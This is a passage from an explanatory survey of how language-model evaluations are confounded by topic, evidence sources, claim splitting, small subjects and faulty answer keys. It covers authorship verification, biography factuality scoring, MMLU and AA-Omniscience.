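Each model scored each pair once, so the four figures in a column come from the same scores and differ only in which pairs they include. On the misleading pairs, GPT-5-mini scored texts by two people in one conversation higher than texts by one person in two conversations slightly more than half the time, even though its instructions were to focus on style, "not topic similarity".

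The two large language models capture some information about the speaker, since their error rates within a single episode are well below 50%. SentenceBERT captures very little. However, an episode is only a rough stand-in for a topic, because one episode can cover several subjects and two episodes can cover the same subject.

The different-episode result may also be too favourable. Tsaprazlis and colleagues ran a stricter version on a second podcast collection, where they matched same-speaker and different-speaker pairs on the similarity of the episodes' titles, descriptions and categories. GPT-5-mini's error rate there was 25.3%. But about 81% of the same-speaker pairs came from two episodes of one series, while the different-speaker pairs always came from two series. With only cross-series pairs, the error rate rose to 40.2%. Episodes of one show probably have things in common that titles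 and descriptions don't capture, such as recurring jokes or names. (Some of the rise could also be real variation in style, if people talk differently on different shows.)

### Topic leakage

"Cross-topic" has a second meaning in this field. In many benchmarks, it describes a test set whose topics do not appear in the training set, so that a verifier can't rely on topic words it learned in training. Topic leakage occurs when the test topics share content with the training topics despite having different labels.

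Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, studied this in fan fiction. Each story's topic label is its "fandom", the existing film, book or show it builds on. When they picked fandoms at random, *X-Men: Evolution* could end up in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set.

To build a set with less overlap, they used a language model to turn each story into a vector and averaged the vectors for each fandom. They started with the fandom least similar to all the others, then repeatedly added the one with the lowest leakage score until they had 70 of about 4,000 fandoms. A fandom's leakage score is its average similarity to the fandoms already chosen multiplied by its highest similarity to any of them. For comparison, they drew five random sets of 70. They split each set into training and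 test data in ten ways, with about 4,450 test pairs each time.

One of the five verifiers they tested was deliberately designed to cheat by ignoring the most common words, such as "the" and "are", and comparing only the rest, which are mostly content words. Its overall score, an average of four measures, was 0.874 on the random sets and 0.852 on the separated set. The score of a method that compares short sequences of characters barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.926.

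The methods' rankings were somewhat steadier on the separated set. The rank correlation between divisions of the data averaged 0.92 there, compared with 0.86 on the random sets (1 means an identical order). On the random sets, the choice of fandoms determined which of the two best methods came first. However, this compares one separated set with five random ones, and the best random set reached 0.89.

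The cheat's remaining score of 0.852 is more informative than its drop of 0.022. Separating training and test topics stops a program from reusing what it learned about particular topics, but this program measures how much the content words of two texts overlap, which also works on unseen topics. It only needs same-author pairs to be closer in topic than different-author pairs, which Wang notes was the case in the competitions that supplied these stories. Authors also have favourite content words, so part of the 0.852 may reflect their real habits. Even so, a test with unseen topics also needs to control the topics within each pair.

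### Language models with the topic held constant

*Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) makes three criticisms of early reports that language models could verify authorship. The reports did not test across genres, so the models may have relied on authors' tendency to write about similar topics. Some of the test texts, such as the Enron emails, were very likely in the models' training data. The reports also used only prompts without worked examples. Later studies control topic more carefully.

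Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, came close to changing only the topic. For each of 50 Twitter users, they showed a model 20 of the user's older posts and asked whether the user had written each of 40 others. Half of the 40 were the user's. The other half came either from random users or from the posts most similar in content to the user's own. They repeated this with three ways of choosing the 50 users, so the results below are given as ranges. F1 here is averaged over both answers, and guessing would score about 50%.

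| Model | Random posts by others | Similar posts by others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93–95% | 76–83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84–87% | 57–72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86–87% | 56–70% |

The negative examples became more similar to the positive ones, which is the same problem that Young's modulus causes in a test of bulk modulus extraction. The effect of topic alone may be smaller than it appears in the table, because a program that searches a large pool for the most similar posts will also find some with similar wording. All three models are long out of date.

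Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (*When Writing Style Drifts*, 2026) took a milder approach in a German benchmark with more than 150,000 pairs. They left topical words in the texts but drew same-author pairs from different stories, different discussion threads or reviews of different stories. They found that F1 fell by up to 21 points as the time between two texts approached ten years. An author may write on different topics years apart, so a low cross-topic score can partly reflect a change in style.

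Much of the other recent evidence comes from PAN, a yearly series of competitions in text forensics. In one of its tasks, a program receives a document by several people and must find where the author changes. This amounts to checking whether each pair of neighbouring sentences or paragraphs has the same author. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the task has explicitly controlled for topic since 2023. It now has three levels: varied topics, little variety in topic, and a single topic with authors whose styles are also similar.

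| System and data | Varied topics | Little variety | One topic, similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PAN 2025 | 85.6% | 81.8% | 66.1% |
| DeBERTa classifier, PAN 2025 | 95.8% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| DeBERTa classifier, PAN 2026 | 100.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

The figures are averages of the F1 for "change" and the F1 for "no change". *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) reports the Claude result, based on 900 documents at each level and no training examples. Random guessing scored about 49%. Claude lost only 4 points at the second level and another 16 at the third. The third level removes the remaining variety in topic but also makes the authors' styles more similar, so the results can't separate the two effects.

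Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, trained a classifier for this task on the output of DeBERTa, a smaller language model. On the 2026 documents, which are fan fiction, the classifier's score rounded to 100% where topics varied. The score fell by more than a third at the second level and rose again at the third, so the levels are not a simple scale of difficulty. The 2026 scores are probably slightly high, because Sung and colleagues tuned the decision threshold on the same data. The drop was much smaller on the 2025 documents, which are Reddit discussions. But *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025), a report on a competition entry, found that over 10% of the sentences in that dataset were exact duplicates. Many short Reddit sentences could have been written by anyone.

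Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, tried to remove content from the comparison. A language model first rewrites both texts in a neutral style. The method then gives the model the first text and its neutral version as an example, and measures how well the model can predict the second text's original wording from its neutral version. Because the neutral version already supplies the content, the score should mostly reflect shared style. Yet with a 24-billion-parameter model, F1 on the PAN 2024 data fell from 84.4% to 80.0% to 68.7% across the three levels. Either some topical information still affects the score, or much of the fall comes from the more similar styles.

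The same study compared two existing models that convert text into vectors, and their ranking reversed when every text had the same topic. With varied topics, a multilingual model scored 83.5% and StyleEmbedding scored 70.2%. With one topic, the multilingual model fell to 57.4%, while StyleEmbedding fell only to 65.0%. StyleEmbedding's developers had trained it to distinguish people in the same conversation. Someone who chose between these models by their scores on varied topics would pick the worse one for single-topic work.

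### When topic is fair evidence

In some uses, there is no reason to ignore topic. A banned user who opens a new account may well return to the same subjects, so a moderator should take them into account. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) warns that methods which remove content can discard useful information. In one case in Wang's survey, hiding every content word lowered F1 by 4.5 points, though in other studies hiding topical words helped when the topic changed.

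How strongly a shared topic suggests a common author depends on who else could have written the text. Suppose that 60% of same-author pairs on a website share a topic, but only 2% of pairs from random users do. By the odds formula for precision, a shared topic multiplies the odds of a common author by 30. If all the candidates instead work in one office and are writing about the same dispute, every pair shares a topic, so a match leaves the odds unchanged.

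A test for the moderator should therefore include topic clues about as often as they occur on the website, and a test for the office dispute should use same-topic pairs. Wang cites a similar principle from forensic work, where validation applies to a procedure for a particular case question, not to a system in general. If test-builders report recall for same-author pairs and the false-positive rate for different-author pairs, each split by topic, users can re-weight the results for their own mix of pairs, as long as the threshold stays the same throughout.

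The test must also take into account how much harm a false match would do. On the different-episode podcast pairs, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 had almost the same equal error rate. But when Tsaprazlis and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of different-speaker pairs passed, GPT-5-mini found 27.7% of the same-speaker pairs and Llama found 13.3%. If one pair in 1,000 came from the same speaker, precision would be about 2.7% for GPT-5-mini and 1.3% for Llama, so nearly all the matches from either model would be false.

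## Checking facts in biographies and in answers on many topics

In the extraction and authorship tests, the test builders had the right answers before they scored the model. When a model writes a biography, evaluators don't know in advance what the text will state, so they have to split it into separate statements and look up each one. The score then depends on which sources they use, and these often differ between topics.

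### Scoring a text claim by claim

In the usual procedure, a person or a language model splits the text into claims, short statements with one piece of information each. A search then finds passages that might confirm the claims, and a judge, again a person or a model, decides whether the passages support each one. Precision is the share of claims with support. Evaluators usually calculate it for each response and then average over responses, so a response with five claims counts as much as one with fifty.

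A claim can lack support because the source contradicts it or, far more often, because the source doesn't cover it. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims from model responses with web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Low precision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most of the unsupported claims are false.

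Splitting the text into claims also affects the score. Song and colleagues criticise SAFE, an earlier automatic method, for breaking a remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Splitting can also drop a condition. One answer in *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) said that gold could lose 20–50% of its price or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the "if". When people repaired incomplete claims, about a quarter of the repaired claims got a different verdict, and far fewer were supported than before.

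### Who decides what an answer should contain

Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone must decide which facts the model should have included, and no list of facts about a person is ever complete.

One solution is to set a target number of facts, K, and not list them. If a response has S supported claims,

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. Take a response with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, for a precision of 75%. With a target of 15, recall is 100% and F1@K is 86%. With a target of 30, recall is 50% and F1@K is 60%. The choice matters just as much in practice. On LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo's score as 95.0% with a target of 64 and 66.4% with a target of 178.

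Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims in responses from all the models they tested. Adding a model that makes many claims can therefore raise K and lower the other models' scores. This kind of recall also measures only quantity, so a biography of a queen could score 100% without mentioning that she was a queen.

The alternative is a reference set of facts, which someone has to compile. Liu and colleagues built two. For 649 questions from real conversations with chatbots, they kept the facts from four language models' answers that web evidence supported. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, they used the facts in popular human answers. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the first set and 17% on the second, while its precision hardly changed (85% and 81%).

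GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the reference facts, which inflates the 77%. But Mistral-7B, which supplied none, also fell from 52% to 13%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater diversity of human answers. The questions differ too, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the reference facts alone. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks have no labels for how complete a response is, so it is also hard to tell which measure of recall is best.

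### The 183 biographies

Much of this work goes back to *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses biographies because they contain specific statements that are rarely matters of opinion, and because their subjects vary widely in nationality, profession and fame. It checks claims against English Wikipedia because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. The score is a claim-level precision, meaning the share of claims that a given source supports, not the share that are true. The paper leaves recall for later work.

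Three systems were asked for biographies of the same 183 people, sampled from those with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected an automatically generated list of the claims in each biography, and other annotators checked those claims against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies attempted | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
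| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Precision | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision without irrelevant claims | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |

(The last row is calculated from the published shares of each label.)

The scores leave out refusals. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0%. The scores also count irrelevant claims as failures. This lowers PerplexityAI's score most, because it searches the web before it answers and often copied results that had little to do with the person.

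Precision also depends on which people the test includes. Min and colleagues defined five levels of fame, based on how often a person appears in Wikipedia and how many views their page gets, and sampled equally from each level. ChatGPT's precision was about 80% for the most famous people and 16% for the most obscure.

Wikipedia might have less information about obscure people. To check this, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare or very rare people and found support for three. If 10% of all unsupported claims about the most obscure people were correct, ChatGPT's score for that group would rise from 16% to about 24%. Thirty claims is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, 26%, would raise the score only to about 38%, so most of the drop was probably real.

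The picture is less clear for a newer model. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, beginning with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own articles. They checked a sample of the claims:

| Distance from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
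| 3 links | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 links | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Under the 2023 definition, precision falls by 38 points. Saeed and Razniewski's own precision figure, which leaves out undecided claims, falls only from 97.9% to 96.5%. Wikipedia had pages for all the subjects one link away but for only 51% of those six links away, so much of the 38-point drop may be due to missing pages. But sources are unlikely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure subject, so the low share of refuted claims doesn't show that the undecided ones are true.

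### Precision and recall on three sets of prompts

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured precision and recall on three sets of prompts. The first asks for biographies of the same 183 people. The second is a sample of 200 prompts from LongFact, spread over its 38 topics. The third is 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection of instructions that a language model derived from existing documents such as web pages and how-to articles.

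For each prompt, their program retrieves a few documents, and a language model extracts a list of facts from them. After removing duplicates and rating the facts for importance, the program uses the list as the reference set for recall. It checks the claims in the model's response against the same documents to calculate precision. Results for two of the six models were:

| | GPT-4o-mini: precision | recall | F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: precision | recall | F1 |
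|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 13.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| LongFact | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| LongForm | 33.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |

The F1 figures average the F1 of each response, so they don't equal the harmonic mean of the two columns beside them. (The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 44.4% on LongFact, but in the table that number is Gemini's recall.)

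Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

GPT-4o-mini's precision was 25 points lower on biographies than on LongFact, and its recall was 33 points lower. These gaps can't be attributed to topic alone, because the evidence came from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google Search for LongFact. A larger source can support more claims, which raises precision, but it can also add facts to the reference set, which makes full recall harder to reach.

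The reference sets were small, averaging 11.4 facts for a biography and 7.4 for a LongFact prompt. A recall of 9.1% therefore means that GPT-4o-mini covered about one of the eleven facts. This is surprisingly low for a biography, and the extraction prompt may be part of the reason. Under that prompt, the model had to choose facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and avoid general statements, so the reference set may well leave out some of the basics that most biographies include. But the prompt was the same for all three sets, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

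Gemini's longer responses help explain the difference between the two models. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini covered slightly more of the reference facts, but its precision was 10 points lower.

### The same people, three very different scores

For the same 183 people, ChatGPT had a precision of 58.3% in 2023, and GPT-4o-mini had 13.3% in 2026. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found far higher precision when they asked GPT-4o for biographies of these people at five lengths. It ranged from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

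| | Min and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Claims split by | A model, then corrected by people | A model | A model, with a different prompt |
| Evidence | English Wikipedia, read by people | A Wikipedia page, then a Google search for each claim still unsupported | Wikipedia documents retrieved once per prompt |
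| Judge | People | A model | A model |
| Precision | 58.3% | 90.5–94.5% | 13.3% |

The gap of almost 80 points is more likely due to retrieval than to the difference between the models. GPT-4o-mini is smaller than GPT-4o and probably knows less about obscure people, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. A person with access to all of Wikipedia can keep looking for support for a claim, and so can a program that runs a new search for it. If a program retrieves documents only once, any correct claim that those documents don't mention counts against the model. Jafari and colleagues found that unsupported claims greatly outnumbered contradicted ones for every model, which fits this explanation.

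How the text is split into claims could also matter. The 2026 study used Song and colleagues' extraction method, which keeps related details together in one claim. Such a claim fails if any detail lacks support, whereas the 2023 method would have split it and given credit for the supported details. Running the 2026 program on the 2023 biographies, which Min and colleagues published with their human labels, would be a direct test.

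Zhao and colleagues similarly tested the automatic version of the 2023 method, which checks claims only against the person's own Wikipedia page. They had people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. The 2023 method agreed with their judgments on 70% of the claims, and the two-step method in the table agreed on 89%. One of the 2023 method's errors was rejecting a correct claim about who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the director's name is on the film's page but not on the actor's.

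Min and colleagues had reported that their best automatic estimates came within two points of the human scores. The two results are compatible because Min's human annotators also relied on Wikipedia, and because an average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, if the errors in each direction cancel out.

### The same claims checked twice

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues changed the evidence while keeping the responses, claims and judge the same. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they tested five training methods meant to make models more factual. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the resulting models with the original.

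They first checked each claim in the biographies against ten web search results for that claim. Then they checked the same claims against the person's own article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For the untrained model, precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. It fell by about 20 points for all the methods that gave long answers. (The fifth method produced answers of about one sentence, with fewer than one claim on average.)

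The published averages allow a rough reconstruction of what happened to the 27.6 claims in a typical biography by the untrained model:

| | Web results support it | Web results don't |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages support it | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wikipedia passages don't | 7 | 15 |

So the drop comes from about seven claims per biography that the judge found support for on the web but not in the Wikipedia passages.

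The experiment doesn't establish that Wikipedia lacks these facts, because the search method changed along with the source. The web test searched Google for each claim, while the Wikipedia test used a keyword search to pick 25-word passages from a single article. A fact could be in the article but spread over two passages, or in a passage that uses different words. It could also be on another Wikipedia page, like the director's name, or be newer than 2023.

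A human audit indicates that the web figure of 35.1% is more likely to be too low than too high. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the web check's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. For the Wikipedia check, they confirmed 76% of acceptances and 78% of rejections. They saw at most ten passages from each article, so the audit can't show how often the search missed the right passage.

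The source of the evidence also affected the ranking. One method, FactGRPO, scored slightly below the untrained model with evidence from the web but significantly above it with evidence from Wikipedia.

Replacing the web with Wikipedia doesn't always matter this much. *FactAlign* (2024) made this change on LongFact and reports very little impact. The counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. A high correlation is possible even if every score drops by 20 points, so this mainly shows that comparisons between responses still hold. Amatya and colleagues found the same when they retested FactAlign's model on LongFact. Its lead over the original model was 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 points with Wikipedia. The program in that test searched 33 million passages from across Wikipedia rather than a single article, which may be why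 the lead changed so little.

### Biographies and other topics with the same evidence

The 21-point drop for the untrained model is nearly as large as GPT-4o-mini's 25-point gap between biographies and LongFact, so the change of source could explain much of that gap. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both 2026 studies tested, also suggest this. Jafari and colleagues measured its precision at 8.0% on biographies with Wikipedia and 35.9% on LongFact with Google. Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% on biographies with web evidence. The close match is partly luck, because Amatya and colleagues used a larger set of people and searched for each claim separately.

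But biographies also score lower when both kinds of answer are checked against the same source. Amatya and colleagues used web search for both biographies and a set of general factual instructions, and the untrained model's precision was 61.8% on the general instructions, 27 points higher than on biographies. In the tests by Song and colleagues, which used Google Search throughout, GPT-4o had an F1@K of 86.7% on LongFact and 56.7% on biographies. All 16 models scored lower on biographies, by 27 to 56 points.

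Part of the 27-point difference comes from padding. In one of these tests, the model had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, so it wrote that garden designers design gardens and consider the climate. Both claims raised the score because web sources support them. After Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, the untrained model's precision was 28.3% on biographies and 49.1% on the general instructions, a difference of 21 points. That correction may be too strong, since the auditors agreed with the filter on only 55% of the claims it had marked as irrelevant.

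The selection of subjects probably explains more. Two fifths of the people in the 2023 sample come from the two most obscure levels. GPT-4 wrote the LongFact prompts, presumably about subjects that language models know and that many web pages cover. Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller difference with GPT-4o. At about 100 words, its precision was 98.1% on non-person subjects such as the Hendra virus and 94.5% on biographies. At about 500 words, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

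Tests with the same name can contain different items. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, and the same model's scores on that version and the 2024 version differed by about 19 points.

Keeping to one subject can also make a long answer less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. They attribute this to the model first using the facts it recalls most reliably, then turning to less reliable details. They found little evidence for two other explanations, that early errors lead to later ones and that the model handles long texts poorly. When a prompt asks for 500 words about one obscure person, the model runs out of reliable facts early.

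## Reading one subject's score in a general knowledge test

A test with a fixed answer key avoids most problems with evidence, because nobody has to search for support for each claim. But its score for a single subject can still mislead. The subject may have few questions or unusually hard ones, the key may contain mistakes, or someone may have quoted that subject only because its score was good.

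Two general tests illustrate these problems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. AA-Omniscience has questions with short factual answers, and the model can decline to answer.

### Subjects of unequal size and difficulty

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. It leaves out "miscellaneous" because that subject's questions have too little in common. The other 56 subjects have between 91 questions (college physics) and 1,534 (professional law), with a median of 173. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is about ±8 points in college physics, ±6 in a subject of median size and ±2 in professional law.

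Subjects also differed in difficulty. For every marketing question, more than half of the models answered correctly, while for most abstract algebra questions, fewer than half did. A score of 70% would therefore be ordinary in marketing and very good in abstract algebra, at least among these models. A subject score is hard to interpret without other models' results on the same questions.

Even then, small differences may be due to chance. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) gave several models 204 written astronomy problems. GPT-5.5 scored 70.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.1%, a difference of five or six questions. Their uncertainty intervals overlapped, and Lama and colleagues advise against treating such small gaps as definitive rankings.

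### The best of 57 subjects

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of exactly 80% in each of 57 subjects, and the test has 100 questions per subject. The measured scores will still differ, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If q is the chance that one particular subject reaches a given score, then

chance that at least one of 57 subjects reaches it = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁷

A particular subject has only about a 1.3% chance of scoring 89% or more, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of the 57 will. On average, the highest-scoring subject gets about 89% and the lowest-scoring about 70%, although the model is equally good at both.

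A developer who quotes only the best subject would thus report 89% when the model's true accuracy is 80%. Adding the usual 95% interval wouldn't help, because it runs from about 83% to 95% and excludes the true value. That interval assumes the subject was chosen in advance, but this one was chosen because it had the highest score of the 57.

The developer can avoid this problem by naming the subject before running the test, or by testing the top-scoring subject again on new questions, where this model would average 80%. If neither is possible, the developer can report intervals of about ±13 points, which would contain the true accuracy in all 57 subjects at once about 95% of the time. Publishing all 57 scores also lets readers see how far the best one is above the rest.

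On MMLU, chance affects scores most in the subjects with the fewest questions. If a model were equally good at every subject, its best and worst scores would usually come from small subjects like college physics, and hardly ever from large ones like professional law.

### Wrong answers in the key

Students helped collect MMLU's questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no correct answer or more than one, and wrong answer keys. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. The estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, presumably because the sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones.

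Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions, compared with 26% for logical fallacies, the next worst. One virology question's answers included sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The answer key was wrong for 30% or 33% of the sampled virology questions (the paper gives both figures). Many of the questions with wrong keys were fairly easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the questions were converted from their source, usually a virology textbook.

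If 30% of a test's answer keys are wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly will score only about 70%. Ten leading models of the time scored between 86% and 93% on the 43 virology questions without errors. With the faulty questions included, they scored between 55% and 60%, which would suggest a serious weakness in virology.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes the rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to first, but the 16th place is from a longer list of models and the first place is from a list of only ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. On the cleaned set of 43 questions, the best model scored 93% (40 correct) and the worst scored 86% (37 correct), a difference of three questions. The cleaned set corrects the general level of the scores, but it is too small to rank these models.

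In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when faulty questions were removed. Faulty questions can't explain this drop alone, because they would have to make up at least 84% of the subject, and even virology had only 57%. Something else in the evaluation pipeline probably differed between the two scores, such as how a program extracted the answers.

These models are all long out of date, but the original answer keys still affect any new run of the original test. The rechecked questions are available as MMLU-Redux 2.0. In their paper, Gema and colleagues label the errors without replacing the keys, so the simplest correction is to leave out the faulty questions. They also found that some of the errors persist in MMLU-Pro, a harder test that reuses some MMLU questions.

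### Borrowing information from other subjects

Removing faulty questions leaves a small subject with even fewer questions, which makes its score less precise. A statistical model can recover some of the lost precision by using results from other subjects, because a language model that does well in one subject usually does well in the rest. In the data that Xie and colleagues used, the median correlation between two subjects' scores was 0.916.

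The simplest way to borrow information is to move each subject's score towards the model's average:

adjusted score = average + B × (score − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the subject's score, and τ is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across subjects. In the example with 57 equal subjects, τ is 0, so B is 0 and the lucky 89% is adjusted to 80%. If true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, B would be 0.5 and the adjusted score would be 84.5%. The score for a subject with as many questions as professional law would hardly change, because its standard error is about 1 point and B is 0.94.

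Xie and colleagues use a more elaborate method that also takes the individual questions into account. Each model has an ability θ in each subject. Each question has an easiness d and a discrimination a, which measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + d))

The method estimates all of these together, along with a general ability for each model. It looks for the values that minimise

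the sum over subjects of (misfit ÷ number of questions) + λ × the sum over subjects of (distance from general ability)

"Misfit" is how badly the estimates predict the actual answers. "Distance" is the sine of the angle between the list of the models' abilities in one subject and the list of their general abilities. It is 0 if the two lists are identical. If λ is 0, abilities in each subject are estimated separately, and if λ is very large, each model's estimated ability is the same in every subject. Xie and colleagues choose a value in between by checking how well the method predicts held-out answers.

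They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true abilities, using 100 models and 18 subjects with 50 to 100 questions each. The method estimated subject abilities much more accurately than estimating each subject separately did, however much the subjects differed. Assuming one ability for all subjects worked just as well when the subjects were similar, but clearly less well when they weren't.

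Models ranked in almost the same order on most MMLU subjects as they did on general ability. The rank correlation with general ability was 0.981 for virology and practically 1 for professional psychology, but only 0.697 for global facts and 0.442 for college mathematics. A model's rank on other subjects is therefore a poor guide to its rank on those two.

The method also gave a discrimination of zero to 2,589 questions, about a fifth of the total. On average, models got only 17.1% of them right, which is worse than guessing among four options, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse than weaker ones. Wrong answer keys would have this effect, because a model that knows the true answer is marked wrong, but so would very tempting wrong options. Many of these questions are in virology, college chemistry, formal logic and professional law, and Gema and colleagues had found errors in more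 than 10% of the questions in each of these subjects. Questions with zero discrimination don't affect the estimated abilities, so the method may partly correct for wrong keys that nobody has checked.

An adjusted score partly reflects the model's performance in other subjects, so it is useful for reducing noise but less useful for detecting an unusual strength or gap. For example, if a developer trained a model intensively on anatomy alone, the adjustment would pull its anatomy score towards its general level.

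The high correlations may also be specific to this collection of models. About 98% were community-made variants of a few base models, and their sizes ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. When a sample includes both very weak and very strong models, the strong ones tend to score higher in every subject. A few leading models of similar overall strength could differ more from subject to subject. Because Xie and colleagues scale the abilities to average zero in each subject, the results can be used to compare models in law, but not to tell whether a model knows more law than chemistry.

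### Accuracy, index and "hallucination rate"

A model can score about 25% on MMLU by guessing alone. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The model has no search tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a).

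Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these counts:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of 36 models in 2025.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering partially, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, but a model with a lower hallucination rate can give more wrong answers. A model with 80% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate answers 10% of all questions wrongly, while one with 20% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate answers 16% wrongly. A model can also get a very low rate by declining almost everything. In September 2026,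 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The three figures are linked. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions,

index = 100 × (A − H × (1 − A))

so any two of them give the third.

### The results up to December 2026

The top scores have risen quickly since the test came out. The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues with later results from Artificial Analysis, including those on its current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

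| | Highest index | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| December 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |

The last row uses different questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which leaves out "saturated" questions, those so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models scored lower on it even though they had not changed, so the new version is unlikely to explain why the top index rose from 44 to 67.

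Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Astra also came second in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

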